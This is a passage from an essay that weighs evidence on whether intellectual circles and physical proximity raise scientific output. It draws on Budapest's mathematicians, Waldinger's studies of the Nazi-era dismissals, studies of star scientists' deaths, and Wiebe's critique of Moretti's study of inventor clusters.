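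Budapest also had real mathematical circles. Fejér, who became a professor there in 1911, sat in cafés with his students, solving problems and telling stories about mathematicians he had known. Pólya said that almost everyone his age had been drawn to mathematics by Fejér. In the early 1930s Erdős, Pál Turán and a group of unemployed friends often met near a statue in a Budapest park. They worked on graph theory and other discrete mathematics, now the largest field of mathematical research in Hungary. But not everyone was this close to the leading figures. Agnes Berger, who studied under Fejér, recalled that a Budapest professor never sat down with a graduate student as American professors did.

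Other people have stressed the scientists' gifts. Frank reports that von Kármán, von Neumann and Teller could all multiply huge numbers in their heads, but adds that nobody can prove such gifts were more common in Hungary than elsewhere in Europe. Friedman's *The Martian Gene* proposes a genetic study of the Martians' children, of whom there were at least sixteen. The study might show that the Martians had unusual genes, but few people doubt that they were gifted. To find out whether Budapest had more gifted people than Prague or Warsaw, researchers would have to study the rest of the population.

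The contest gives better evidence of sorting, because contestants took it before they went to university and could join a circle there. Hersh and John-Steiner name nine winners from before 1929 who later became famous, including Fejér, von Kármán and Teller. With two prizes a year, the contest can have awarded only about 70 by then, so at least one prize in eight went to somebody who became famous. Winning may itself have helped their careers, but a four-hour exam at about eighteen still seems to have picked out future stars remarkably well. It missed some, including Erdős, who said he had not done terribly well in such contests, and Pólya, who never handed in his paper.

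Fejér himself was known while still at school in the provincial town of Pécs. Rátz, who led a problem group in Budapest, reportedly often opened its meetings by announcing that Lipót Weisz, as Fejér was then called, had sent in another beautiful solution.

However, ability at eighteen is not the same as inborn ability, and the timing is evidence for the effect of the setting. The mathematician John Horváth told Hersh and John-Steiner that only a few people in Hungary did mathematics before 1900, and that from then on a major mathematician appeared every year. The inborn gifts of a population cannot change that fast, so something in the surroundings must have changed. It is hard to say what, because civil rights, better schools, the journal and the contest all arrived within about thirty years. Fejér was fourteen when the journal started, so the journal could be the cause, but the dates fit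 most of the other explanations too.

Horváth compares Hungary with Prussia, where Jews gained civil rights in 1812 and mathematicians such as Carl Jacobi soon appeared. He also noticed that many Hungarian mathematicians who began their careers after the First World War were sons of Protestant ministers. He suspects that the Jewish mathematicians and the ministers' sons both came from families whose sons would once have become clergy, and had turned from religious study to mathematics. This is plausible, but he chose Hungary and Prussia because mathematicians had appeared there, and he mentions no country where emancipation had no such result.

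The influence of friends on each other is another reason why the high proportion of Jewish mathematicians is weak evidence of an inherited gift. In a simulation by Shalizi and Thomas, people copy their friends and tend to have friends like themselves, and a trait that has no effect on a choice can become a strong predictor of it. If boys in Budapest mostly had friends of the same background, an enthusiasm for mathematics could have spread much further in one community than in another, even if the two were equally talented.

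### Comparisons that help

Comparing a person's work before and after joining a circle removes the effect of anything about them that stays the same. Fejér published his most famous theorem in December 1900, as a fourth-year student, so the café circle that later formed around him cannot explain it. But joining may also bring a salary or a good library, and people often join just as their work starts to go well, so a researcher should check whether it was already improving beforehand. Economists have made this before-and-after comparison on a large scale with inventors who move between cities.

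Another approach is to compare members with people who almost became members, such as applicants whom a club narrowly rejected. They should resemble the members in ability and ambition, and ideally differ only in having missed the meetings. In the 1920s Hungary limited Jews to 5% of university students, which kept out many able people for reasons unrelated to their ability. But the excluded students lost the university as well as its circles, and many of the most talented went abroad, so comparing them with the students who got in would reveal little about the effect of circles.

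Shalizi and Thomas mention a related method, which is to find someone who resembles a person's friends but could not have influenced that person. For a circle, this might be an old friend who emigrated before the meetings began and lost touch. If members resemble one another in their work no more than they resemble the emigrant, sorting is probably enough to explain the resemblance. Any further resemblance could come from influence or from surroundings the emigrant no longer shared.

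Another way to separate the two is to look at what members produced apart. The careers of the Hungarians who left in the 1920s suggest that they did not need Budapest to keep working well. Von Neumann went to Berlin and then Princeton, and Pólya to Zurich and then Stanford. But these places had plenty of other good mathematicians, so the emigrants had new colleagues to replace the old ones.

Turán's experience is closer to real isolation. In September 1940 the authorities sent him to a forced labour camp in Transylvania, where he worked in a storage yard for railway logs. Without paper, he solved in his head the problem of how many links a network can have if no group of a given size within it is completely connected. Nobody helped him with the solution, but he had thought of the question that summer, after a letter from George Szekeres, a friend from the park who was then in Shanghai. The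 officer who gave him the job in the yard had seen his manuscripts at a printer's. The theorem would count as solo work, but Turán probably would not have had the question or the time to work on it without the people who knew him.

Random assignment would remove sorting, and researchers have tried it with students. *Estimating Peer Effects among College Students* (2024) describes an experiment that randomly paired students in an important science course at a large public university. The researchers found no evidence that a partner's characteristics affected a student's results, though models that linked the two partners' results sometimes did find an effect. Working with a stranger in one course is very different from arguing with friends for ten years, so this is only slight evidence against circles having an effect.

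### When the circle makes the talent

Collins holds that great thinkers are made rather than born. Supporters of the network theory can therefore reasonably reply that if a circle helped make its members able, comparing them with equally able outsiders will miss part of the circle's effect.

The earlier example shows how much they might miss. Suppose ten young people form a circle when only one of them is in the top 1%, and over several years the circle brings four others up to that level. The circle has raised the group's expected number of breakthroughs from 0.1 to 0.5. But a researcher who compares the members with ten outsiders of the same adult ability, five of them in the top 1%, will expect 0.5 breakthroughs from each group and conclude that the circle had no effect.

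The reply works if researchers measured ability after the circle had begun to change it, and if members improved more than similar people elsewhere. It doesn't work for ability that was visible beforehand. Rátz recognised von Neumann's talent at school, and two mathematicians from Fejér's circle, Mihály Fekete and Gábor Szegő, tutored him. If they taught him because he was already exceptional, his talent is part of the reason he had such good tutors.

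A circle can also direct talent into a field without making anyone more able. Pólya studied law, languages, philosophy and physics before he settled on mathematics. If he stayed because of Fejér's influence, mathematics gained a great deal, though some other subject may have lost as much. Someone who wants progress in a particular field would still count that gain as a success.

In Hungary, the school journal is the strongest case for this reply. Erdős said pupils actually learned to solve problems there, and Gallai, one of the friends from the park, believed the journal had done more than anything else for Hungarian mathematics. Szegő remembered waiting eagerly for each issue between 1908 and 1912. He soon knew the other solvers' names and envied those whose solutions were simpler or wittier than his. This looks like a peer effect, but it worked by post among pupils who mostly had no need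 to meet, so it is weak evidence for the value of dense circles.

The journal would also make a good test, because it listed everyone who sent in a correct solution, including pupils who never became well known. A researcher could follow them and compare them with pupils who had equally good marks at schools that did not subscribe to the journal. Keen pupils would still be more likely to send in solutions, so it would be better to compare whole schools than individual pupils.

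The reply is most convincing for people who are still learning their trade. In studies of German universities, the economist Fabian Waldinger found that the loss of eminent scientists harmed doctoral students but had little measurable effect on the professors who had worked beside them.

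## What happened when scientists lost their colleagues

Waldinger could study this because the Nazi government broke up research groups for reasons unrelated to how well their members worked together. In April 1933 it passed a law expelling Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which included most professors. One Jewish grandparent was enough for a scientist to lose his post, and his colleagues often didn't know he had one. Economists call an event like this a natural experiment. It changes people's surroundings for reasons unrelated to their productivity, so researchers can treat its effect as causal.

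The sudden loss of a colleague is a better test than a famous success because the researcher starts from the event and follows every scientist it affected, including those who have been forgotten. The sorting of talented people into the same groups is also much less of a problem, because the remaining scientists are as talented after the loss as before.

Other things may have changed at the same time, so the researcher also needs a comparison group that lost nobody. Suppose chemists in departments that lost colleagues went from 2.0 papers a year to 1.6, while chemists elsewhere went from 1.7 to 1.5. Output fell by 0.4 in the affected departments and by 0.2 in the others, so losing colleagues accounts for a fall of 0.2 papers a year. This estimate holds even if the affected departments were better to begin with, as long as output in both groups would have changed by the same amount without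 the losses.

### The professors who stayed in Germany

In *Peer effects in science*, Waldinger (2012) followed the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938. He found no evidence that professors who lost colleagues in their own department became less productive, even when those colleagues were very eminent.

An earlier draft, *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2009), describes the method in detail. In 1933 and 1934 the government dismissed 13.6% of physicists, 13.1% of chemists and 18.3% of mathematicians. Those dismissed were unusually good scientists. The physicists among them accounted for 39% of the citations to their field's pre-1933 papers and included 6 of its 15 past or future Nobel laureates. Losses varied widely between departments. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 mathematicians and 9 of its 21 physicists, but none of its 17 chemists. Many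 posts stayed empty for years, partly because the states did not want to pay a successor's salary on top of the dismissed professor's pension.

Waldinger measured output by counting papers in leading journals and the citations those papers received over the next 50 years. He found no local effect when he looked separately at scientists under and over 50, or when he left out the turbulent years of 1933 and 1934. He also found none when he counted only colleagues in the same specialism as peers, such as the other theoretical physicists in a department. These groups had 3.5 members on average.

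The scientists who stayed might have benefited from the dismissals in ways that hid the harm of losing colleagues, such as by getting a vacant professorship or a better laboratory. But Waldinger found that promotions were no more common in the affected departments. The results were also similar for mathematicians and theoretical physicists, who had little use for a dismissed colleague's laboratory.

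The finding is firmer in some subjects than in others. The draft works out how much harm the data could have missed if an average department lost one Nobel laureate or, in mathematics, one of the top 20 researchers:

| | Physics | Chemistry | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average papers per scientist per year | 0.47 | 1.69 | 0.33 |
| Largest fall that fits the data | 0.0017 | 0.05 | 0.054 |
| That fall as a share of the average | 0.4% | 3% | 16% |

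The result for mathematics is weak because it doesn't rule out a 16% fall, which would be serious. The figure for physics looks extremely precise partly by luck, because Waldinger's best estimate was that physicists published slightly more after losing a laureate. With the same margin of error around an estimate of zero, the data would not have ruled out a fall of about 7%.

Losing a colleague also does not undo all the benefits of having worked with him. A physicist who had worked beside Max Born for ten years kept what he had learned when Born was forced out. The data end in 1938, which leaves little time for slower effects to appear. According to Yuki Onozuka's 2012 review of the published article, which appeared in a Japanese labour studies journal, Waldinger acknowledges that the short period may be one reason he found no effect. The study is therefore good evidence that established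 professors did not depend on their colleagues from year to year, but weaker evidence that their colleagues had never helped them.

### Co-authors and doctoral students

Waldinger's 2008 draft, *Peer Effects in Science*, estimated that losing a co-author of average quality reduced a scientist's output by 12.5% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. The 2009 draft gives 13% for physics and the same 16.5% for chemistry. The abstract of the published article covers only local colleagues and gives no figure for co-authors, so these estimates are best treated as provisional. They also exclude mathematics, where only one of the scientists who stayed had lost a co-author.

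Some fall in output is unsurprising, since co-authors will publish fewer joint papers once one of them has left the country. Waldinger therefore counted only the papers written without the dismissed co-author. That count still fell, even though the scientists left behind should have had more time for other work. They may have missed their co-author's criticism or encouragement, or wasted time on joint projects they could not finish alone.

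The decline depended on the quality of the lost co-authors, not their number, which makes grief an unlikely explanation. It occurred only when the collaboration was recent; scientists who had last published with the dismissed colleague in 1928 or earlier showed no decline. Physicists who lost a prolific co-author recovered after some years.

Most of these partners worked at different universities. In physics, only about 4% of papers had a co-author on the teaching staff of the same university, though the data leave out assistants and doctoral students, who probably wrote many joint papers with their professors.

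The quality of local professors mattered a great deal to doctoral students. *Quality matters* (Waldinger, 2010) used the expulsion of mathematics professors to estimate the effect of a one-standard-deviation rise in the quality of a department's faculty, roughly the difference between an average department and one better than five-sixths of the others. This rise increased a doctoral student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points, of becoming a full professor by 10 points, and of having their work cited at all by 16 points.

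This fits Collins's chains of teachers and pupils, though it doesn't show what the teachers passed on. Clarivate's *Web of Science Backfiles Illuminate a Dark Past*, an article based on an interview with Waldinger, lists lost publishing opportunities and personal contacts among the causes, as well as lost mentoring. A famous professor can help a student get a chair without improving the student's mathematics. The effect on citations is harder to explain that way, though well-connected people may also be cited more.

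The abstract of another version of *Peer Effects in Science* suggests that students and professors differed because young researchers do not yet have a professional network outside their own university, so they depend much more on the people around them.

### Why the departments declined anyway

In the late 1930s a Nazi official reportedly asked the mathematician David Hilbert how mathematics was doing in Göttingen now that it was free of Jewish influence. "There is no mathematics in Göttingen anymore," Hilbert is said to have replied. The department had collapsed, though its remaining professors carried on much as before.

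Waldinger's *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016), which an essay on Progress Forum summarises, helps explain this. It compares the dismissals with the Allied bombing of university buildings. Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, four times as much as losing 10% of its buildings. The bombed departments recovered and by 1970 were doing better than those that had not been bombed. Departments that had lost scientists were still behind in 1980, almost fifty years after the dismissals.

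The long decline came from recruitment, because departments that had lost their best people stopped attracting or choosing equally good successors. In the Clarivate interview, Waldinger leaves open whether the departments could no longer recognise good candidates or good candidates no longer wanted to come. Losing someone in the top 5% of scientists did several times as much long-run damage as losing an average one.

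A place can be outstanding for decades even if its established members do little to improve one another's work, because good people attract good people. This matters a great deal to someone who wants a strong department. It matters less to a whole field, because the recruits Göttingen failed to attract could work elsewhere. Princeton, for example, took in Einstein, von Neumann and Wigner. A historian of Göttingen could easily credit conversation among its mathematicians for success that came largely from recruitment.

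### When a star scientist dies

Unexpected deaths provide a similar test outside a dictatorship. In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang studied the collaborators of eminent life scientists who died while still active. The collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8% on average after the death and did not recover. A 2008 draft covering 8,220 co-authors had put the fall at 5 to 10%, according to MIT News.

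The fall was sharper for collaborators whose research overlapped more with the star's. Physical closeness mattered less, and according to Waldinger, co-authors at the star's own university suffered no more than those elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the star's influence followed the boundaries of a scientific field, which they call an "invisible college".

In Germany, output fell only among recent co-authors. But Waldinger notes that in an early version of the American study, output fell no more steeply among recent co-authors than among people who had worked with the star long before. If past collaborators were affected as much as current ones, the end of regular conversation cannot be the whole explanation. The star may also have supported the field in other ways, for instance by convincing people who award grants that its questions were important.

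A later study, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019), examines what happened to a star scientist's subfields after the star died. It compares subfields affected by 452 deaths with similar ones that had not lost a star. Collaborators published less in the affected subfields, as the earlier study would predict, but other scientists published more, by 8.6% according to their working paper. Many of the additional authors had not worked in the field before. They drew on different earlier research, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

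Azoulay and colleagues find that outsiders seem reluctant to challenge a field's leader while the leader is alive. Even after a leader's death, outsiders entered only the subfields that were less hostile to ideas from outside. Collins's law of small numbers similarly predicts that a leading figure's death makes room for newcomers, because it frees one of a field's few positions.

This complicates the case for close groups, because part of the members' success may have come at the expense of outsiders. A historian who follows only the members of a successful circle will see them help one another but miss the people who stayed away because the circle controlled the subject. The effect is probably weaker for a group like the Inklings, who had no control over which novels other people could publish. A leading group in the modern life sciences has much more power, because scientists there depend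 on large grants and on reviewers from their own field.

### Collaborators, colleagues and competitors

These studies cover different kinds of peers in different countries, so their results are hard to compare directly. The economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran used the collapse of the Soviet Union to measure the effects of three kinds at once.

Borjas and Doran had first studied the arrival of Soviet mathematicians in the United States. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), they found that Americans whose work overlapped with the newcomers' published less, and that more of them moved to lower-ranked institutions or stopped publishing. These Americans should have benefited if having more good people on a subject helps everyone who works on it. The Soviets' own papers made up for the lost American papers, but there was no evidence that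 they greatly increased the total.

In *Which Peers Matter?* (2015), Borjas and Doran then studied the mathematicians who had stayed behind. Of the 12,224 mathematicians active before the collapse, 1,051 emigrated. The emigrants had published about twice as many papers in the previous decade as those who stayed. For each mathematician who stayed, Borjas and Doran calculated the share of peers who had left, separately for people who worked on the same topics, people in the same institution and past co-authors.

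The emigrants were not a random sample, and whatever helped one member of a group find a job abroad might also have helped the rest. Borjas and Doran therefore used surnames to predict who would emigrate. Of the mathematicians whose surname appeared in an encyclopedia of Russian Jews, 17.4% left, compared with 7.8% of the others. Someone who chose Jewish co-authors in the early 1980s could not have known that those co-authors would later be more likely to emigrate.

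| Peers who emigrated | Effect on the mathematicians who stayed |
|---|---|
| 10% of people working on the same topics | about 7% more papers |
| 10% of people at the same institution | no consistent effect |
| 10% of co-authors, for the average mathematician | no consistent effect |
| 10% of co-authors, for the 5% with the best co-authors | 8% fewer papers |

The result for institutions supports Waldinger's finding and comes from a different country, sixty years later. The last row agrees with the studies of deceased stars, but it is based on a small part of the sample and would be less convincing without those studies.

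Each figure in the table combines the loss of a peer's advice and ideas with the gain from the job, students and journal space the peer leaves behind. If losing a colleague reduced a mathematician's output by 5% through lost advice and raised it by 5% through a better job, the table would show no effect. So a result of zero doesn't prove that colleagues gave no help. Mathematicians whose institutions lost more people became slightly more likely to publish something in a given year, which suggests that competition mattered. Waldinger's checks on promotions and laboratories make offsetting gains a less likely explanation for his result in Germany.

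### Whether paper counts miss the breakthroughs

A supporter of the network theory could object that this evidence is about ordinary papers, while the theory is about major new ideas. A circle might produce a major new idea without publishing more than other groups.

This objection has considerable merit. Waldinger's 2009 draft leaves out the *Zeitschrift für Physik*, where Werner Heisenberg published his uncertainty principle in 1927, because the database he used lacked the journal's articles after 1927. The journal printed about 700 papers in 1930 alone, so the count misses much of the period's physics, probably including some of the best.

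Even a complete count would contain too few breakthroughs to show whether losing colleagues had halved the rate at which physicists made them. The 248 physicists who kept their posts had each been publishing 0.43 papers a year in the leading journals covered. At that rate, they would have published about 530 papers from 1934 to 1938. If one in a hundred was a breakthrough, there would be about five, divided between the affected and unaffected departments.

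Citations come closer to measuring importance, and here the German evidence is much less precise. The main results that Onozuka reproduces from the published article include an estimate of how far a scientist's yearly citations rise when the average of their colleagues rises by one. This is roughly the β of Manski's equation, where a value of 0.5 would be enough to double a group's output:

| | Physics | Chemistry | Mathematics |
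|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated effect of colleagues | −0.49 | −0.34 | 0.32 |
| 95% confidence interval | −1.46 to 0.48 | −0.86 to 0.18 | −0.20 to 0.83 |

Chemistry is the only subject in which the data clearly rule out a large benefit from local peers. In mathematics the estimate is positive, and the data are consistent even with an effect large enough to double output. Waldinger found no evidence of local peer effects, but on this measure he could have missed a large one.

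The other studies have better evidence on important work, and little of it suggests that sharing a department or a field helps. When Borjas and Doran counted only papers in about forty exceptional journals, such as *Science* and *Nature*, losing colleagues at the same institution still made almost no difference. The Americans who shared a field with the Soviet arrivals became less likely to write what Borjas and Doran call "home run" papers. In the life sciences, the highly cited papers that followed a star's death came disproportionately from outsiders.

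These studies count against the idea that nearby talent reliably improves a scientist's work, but they could easily have missed a rare and very large benefit. A highly cited paper is much more common than a breakthrough, and none of the studies tests whether results vary more in close groups.

### Whether the right people have to share a place

A university department is usually not a creative circle. The average German physics department had about 13 members in 1933, and they rarely wrote papers together. Some may hardly have spoken to one another. Waldinger's study therefore tests whether it helps to have eminent colleagues in the same department, not whether it helps to argue with them every week. Onozuka suspects that the strength of researchers' ties matters more than the distance between them, and that the results might have been different if universities had given researchers more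 chances to talk.

The ties that did matter were those between teachers and students, as in Collins's chains, and those between people working together on the same problems, which are closer to Farrell's pairs than to a whole circle. Helpfulness, as well as productivity, makes such a partner valuable. Waldinger cites research by Alexander Oettl, who extended the work on the deaths of star scientists and found that losing a co-author whom colleagues considered very helpful also did a lot of harm.

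Many working partners lived in different cities, but German scientists still met in person. They travelled to conferences and moved often between universities. In the summer of 1922 Niels Bohr lectured in Göttingen for two weeks, and experts in quantum theory came from all over Europe, among them Heisenberg, Wolfgang Pauli and Arnold Sommerfeld. Between meetings they wrote to one another constantly. Collins claims that face-to-face encounters drive intellectual change. He may be right that people need to meet, but for these scientists occasional meetings seem to have been enough.

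In the 2009 draft, Waldinger concludes that bringing established researchers together in one place does not look like a useful way to increase total output, and that funding conferences and collaboration between universities may do more. That is reasonable advice for professors who already know whom they want to work with. It applies much less to students, and it doesn't address how people find their collaborators. All the co-authors in these studies had already met when the researchers began counting, and some may have met because they once worked in the same building.

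## Whether being near other researchers raises output

The organiser of a hub wants to know what happens when researchers arrive, but the studies of lost colleagues measured what happens when they leave. The two effects may not be mirror images, because people who already know each other can keep exchanging ideas by letter after one of them has gone. Economists have also studied arrivals, using inventors who changed cities, laboratories that had to change buildings, and start-ups that rented offices next to strangers.

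The studies measured different things. A newcomer to a hub might adopt a useful tool from a colleague, start a project with someone new, produce more work, or produce something important. Any of these can happen without the others. A better graphing program does not by itself make a researcher's papers better, and two people who start a joint project may each drop another project to make time for it.

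### Copying a neighbour's tools

*Proximate (Co-)Working* (Roche, Oettl and Catalini, 2023) studied a building that is much more like a hub than a city or a university department is. It was one of the largest co-working spaces for technology companies in the United States, and 251 start-ups rented offices there between August 2014 and January 2017. About 35% of the start-ups closed or left each year, and the data include them.

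The start-ups had little say over their neighbours. When an office fell vacant, the managers offered it to the next company on a waiting list, which put technology and local companies first. Roche, Oettl and Catalini (2022) called this assignment random in an earlier version of their paper, *(Co-)Working in Close Proximity*. The accepted version calls it "exogenous", which is more accurate because a company's place depended on which office happened to be free, not on a lottery. To check this, they compared pairs of companies and found that neighbours were no more alike than companies further apart.

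They then looked at whether a start-up adopted a web technology, such as a program that tracks errors on a website, that another company on its floor already used. Having an office within 20 metres' walk of the other company raised the probability by 2.5 percentage points. Beyond 20 metres, companies on the same floor influenced one another no more than companies on different floors did. This range extended to about 30 metres if the route between two offices passed through a kitchen or another common area. Neighbours had the most influence when there were many rival products and none when there were few, as one would expect if neighbours were giving each other advice.

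Companies gained more from being near companies unlike themselves. Being near each other raised the probability of copying by 3.7 percentage points when two companies had different industries and different kinds of customer, and by about 1.4 points when they shared one or the other.

Every Friday the building had a lunch for about 250 people, and the managers recorded the order in which guests checked in. Neighbours went to more of the same lunches and were more likely to stand within five places of each other in the queue. Companies copied each other most when they were close together, unlike each other and often at the same lunches. But left to themselves, neighbours who differed seem to have been less likely to queue together than those who were alike.

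The waiting list determined where companies sat, but companies chose whether to attend the lunches, and those that went may already have been keener to learn. The same doubt applies to the funding result. Start-ups that went to the lunches and had moderately varied neighbours were the most likely to raise early funding, or to raise more than a million dollars, but founders who enjoy meeting strangers over lunch are probably also good at meeting investors.

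Roche and colleagues have good evidence that near neighbours copy one another's tools, but much weaker evidence that copying made the companies more successful. Copying may not help a company, because the tool it copies may be a bad one.

### Starting a collaboration

The economist Robert Solow expected to make a career in statistics and probability models until he began talking regularly with Paul Samuelson, whose office was near his. He later said that the location of his office and their friendship had "a major influence on the direction my career took". Both men won Nobel prizes, so this is another success story, and whoever assigned the offices may have expected the two to get on.

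*Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* (Catalini, 2018) describes how asbestos removal changed which laboratories were near each other at the Jussieu campus in Paris. The French government banned asbestos from public buildings after a 1996 report on its dangers, and clearing the campus took from 1997 to 2014. Laboratories had to move out, often at short notice and with little influence over where they went. As a result, 383 pairs of laboratories came to share a building, and 248 pairs that had shared one no longer did.

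In an average year, only 0.4% of all pairs of laboratories on the campus wrote a paper together. Moving into the same building raised a pair's chance of doing so by about 1.5 percentage points, or 3.5 times that average rate. An organiser who created a hundred new pairs of neighbours could therefore expect only one or two more of them to be collaborating in any given year. The increase also took at least two years to appear. A three-month residency would end long before then, though papers in some fields take less time than in laboratory science.

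Most of the effect came from laboratories that had used different keywords and cited different literature before the moves. Laboratories already working on similar subjects showed no clear gain, perhaps because their researchers would have met at conferences anyway. In the co-working study, too, being near each other helped companies most when they had little in common.

Before the moves began, laboratories that shared a building were 2.75 times as likely to collaborate as those that did not. During the moves the gap was only 14%, too small to distinguish from chance. Much of the original gap therefore seems to have arisen because the campus placed laboratories beside partners they already wanted to work with. Measuring collaboration only in the old buildings would have overstated the effect of proximity.

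Separating two laboratories had no statistically significant effect on whether they collaborated. Matt Clancy, who writes a newsletter on research into innovation, concludes from Catalini's study that physical closeness matters for starting relationships and much less for keeping them going. This fits the German scientists, whose co-authors mostly worked in other cities. But Catalini's estimates are noisy. One is a fall of about a third in joint papers and others are increases, so a real decline could have gone undetected. The separated laboratories did gradually stop citing the same literature.

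New collaborations may also replace old ones. During the moves, the share of a laboratory's campus partnerships with laboratories in its own building rose by 1.6 percentage points, while the share with laboratories in other buildings fell by 3.7 points. Catalini treats these figures as less conclusive than the comparison of pairs, because much else was changing on campus. Still, an organiser who counted only partnerships that began inside a hub would miss any that its members gave up outside it.

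Researchers can meet for the first time without sharing a building. Catalini cites an experiment in which Boudreau and colleagues invited about 400 biomedical researchers to an evening event at Harvard about a new grant and assigned them to rooms at random. Two people who shared a room for the 90-minute session were 75% more likely to apply for a grant together, though the share of pairs who did so rose only from 0.16% to 0.28%. Because the assignment was random, sorting cannot explain the result. The effect was larger for people in the same specialty, contrary to the pattern in Paris. An evening event is also far cheaper than moving 383 pairs of laboratories.

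### Producing more

The best-known evidence that nearness raises output concerns patents. In *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, Moretti (2021) followed 109,846 American inventors from 1971 to 2007. A cluster in this study is everyone in one city who patents in one of five broad fields, such as computer science. In 2007 the San Francisco Bay Area had 26% of the country's computer science inventors, about 870 times as many as the median cluster, in Gainesville, Florida.

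Moretti found an elasticity of 0.0676, meaning that a cluster 10% larger goes with about 0.67% more patents per inventor. Doubling a cluster's size goes with about 5% more (2^0.0676 ≈ 1.048). The effect is modest, but clusters differ enormously in size. A computer scientist who moved from Gainesville to Richmond, Virginia, whose cluster ranks three-quarters of the way up by size, could expect 12% more patents. If the same elasticity held all the way up to the Bay Area's size, moving there from Gainesville would bring about 58% more.

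These figures come from comparing each inventor's output across years, which removes lasting differences in talent. But employers in large clusters may hire people just as their work is taking off. To test for this, Moretti used an event study, which lines up everyone's moves at year zero and compares output before and after. He reported that output was flat before the move and rose as soon as people arrived.

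An event study cannot rule out the effect of shared surroundings, such as a new city subsidy that attracts biologists and pays for better equipment. Moretti therefore used an instrumental variable to isolate changes in cluster size that began elsewhere. For example, Microsoft had three computer-science inventors in Boston in 1996 and was expanding across the country. Its growth in other cities helps predict growth in Boston, but should affect Boston inventors at other companies only by enlarging the local cluster. Using only this kind of growth, Moretti got an elasticity of about 0.05, close to the original figure.

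Sorting and local subsidies had apparently been ruled out, so other people treated the question as settled. Giroud, Liu and Mueller (2024), in *Innovation Spillovers across U.S. Tech Clusters*, cite Moretti for the claim that larger clusters make inventors more productive and do not simply attract more productive ones. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, relied on Moretti's article as its main evidence on technology clusters when funding work on housing policy. It hired the economist Michael Wiebe to extend the analysis slightly. Wiebe recounts in *Moretti replication published in AER* that he found more problems the closer he looked.

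Wiebe (2026) concluded that neither of the two tests had worked. His comment, *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, which the American Economic Review accepted five years after publishing the original, shows that the event study did not use the change in cluster size that comes from moving. If somebody moves from a cluster of 100 people to one of 1,000, the analysis should relate any change in output to that jump. Moretti's estimate for the year of the move also drew on cluster size in other years, so it partly repeated the correlation it was supposed to test. When Wiebe reran the study using the jump, the effect disappeared.

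The instrument failed because of a coding error. The program was meant to subtract last year's number of inventors in a city from this year's, but because nobody had sorted the data by city, it subtracted one city's number from another's. After Wiebe fixed the order, the estimates were no longer statistically significant.

These null results do not show that clusters have no effect. Wiebe points out that the data may record some moves wrongly, which would make a real effect look smaller. If half of the recorded moves never happened, a true gain of 5% would look like about 2.5%, which is much harder to detect. The appendix to Wiebe's comment describes errors that could create false moves. The database places Fremont, California, in three areas, so an inventor who never left Fremont can appear to move. Moretti's program also removed suffixes from names, which turned Paul Hamisch Jr. and Paul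 Hamisch Sr. into one inventor.

The correlation remains in Wiebe's corrected sample, at 0.0588, but economists still lack a convincing reason to think the cluster causes it. Wiebe says Moretti never answered his July 2023 email about the event study, but later refereed the comment and gave useful feedback.

Another difficulty concerns who was in the sample. Moretti studied the top 10% of inventors, ranked by their patents over the whole period. This is retrospective selection. Someone who moved to a large cluster and flourished there would often make the top 10%, while an equally promising person who moved and floundered would not. The estimates change a great deal with the group:

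| Inventors, ranked by lifetime patents | Elasticity | Change in patents per inventor when a cluster doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 0.0676 | +4.8% |
| Everyone | 0.0182 | +1.3% |
| Bottom 90% | −0.0346 | −2.4% |

Moretti reported the first two estimates and Wiebe the third. Wiebe suggests that large clusters may crowd out less productive inventors. But ranking people by their eventual success distorts both the top and bottom rows, since anyone who did badly after moving to a large cluster would tend to end up in the bottom row. The middle row avoids this problem, and it shows almost no advantage from a larger cluster.

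Wiebe's two main criticisms don't apply to another part of Moretti's article, a case study of Rochester, New York. In 1996 about half the inventors there worked for Kodak. Digital cameras then destroyed the market for film, and the number of Kodak inventors in Rochester fell from 1,254 in 1997 to 204 in 2007. Moretti followed inventors in the city who worked for other companies and did not work on photography. Their output fell by about a fifth relative to that of inventors elsewhere.

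This effect is larger than the national figures would predict, and the other inventors in Rochester did not cause film's collapse. But Rochester is only one city, and a city that loses its main employer can also lose specialist suppliers, investors and tax revenue. Xerox, another large Rochester employer, was also in trouble, though leaving out its inventors made little difference to a simpler version of the comparison. Moretti calls the result consistent with an effect of cluster size, but "by no means direct proof".

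The newest study, Murata and Nakajima's *Marshall meets Bartik* (2026), gets around the sorting problem differently, by using state income taxes. If New Jersey raises taxes on high earners, some of its best inventors become more likely to leave, and a few will end up in Silicon Valley. The New Jersey tax should have no other influence on patents in California. Using 9,178 moves by top inventors from 1977 to 2009, they estimate that one extra arrival raises patenting by local inventors by 6%. The estimate is 4% for inventors who neither worked for the newcomer's organisation nor shared a patent with them. They also define top inventors by their patents over the previous ten years, which avoids Moretti's problem of using later success.

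A gain of 6% from one person is surprisingly large. By Moretti's elasticity, a cluster would have to grow to about 2.4 times its size to have the same effect on each inventor. The Silicon Valley area received about 22 top inventors a year, so if each had really raised local patenting by 6%, a year's arrivals would together have more than tripled it. The estimate probably describes places that seldom attract a top inventor better than the largest clusters. Murata and Nakajima also measure total patents by local inventors, which can rise because more people begin to patent, even if existing inventors produce no more than before. High taxes may also drive executives and investors to the same places as the inventors, which could account for part of the gain.

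Even if a cluster helps, a person may not have to live there. About 81% of American inventors work for firms that also have inventors in other clusters. Giroud and colleagues found that when the cluster around one of a firm's offices grew, the firm's inventors elsewhere patented more, even if they were over 500 miles away. The firm gained only if it had inventors in the growing cluster. Giroud and colleagues compare these inventors to antennas that pick up local knowledge and pass it on. Their method builds on Moretti's, so it deserves the same scrutiny, although they used different data. They also describe work by Atkin, Chen and Popov, who used smartphone locations to identify meetings between employees of different Silicon Valley firms. After such meetings, the firms cited each other's patents more. On this evidence, people pick up ideas face to face, but one or two members of a team may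 be able to do it for the rest.

### Producing something important

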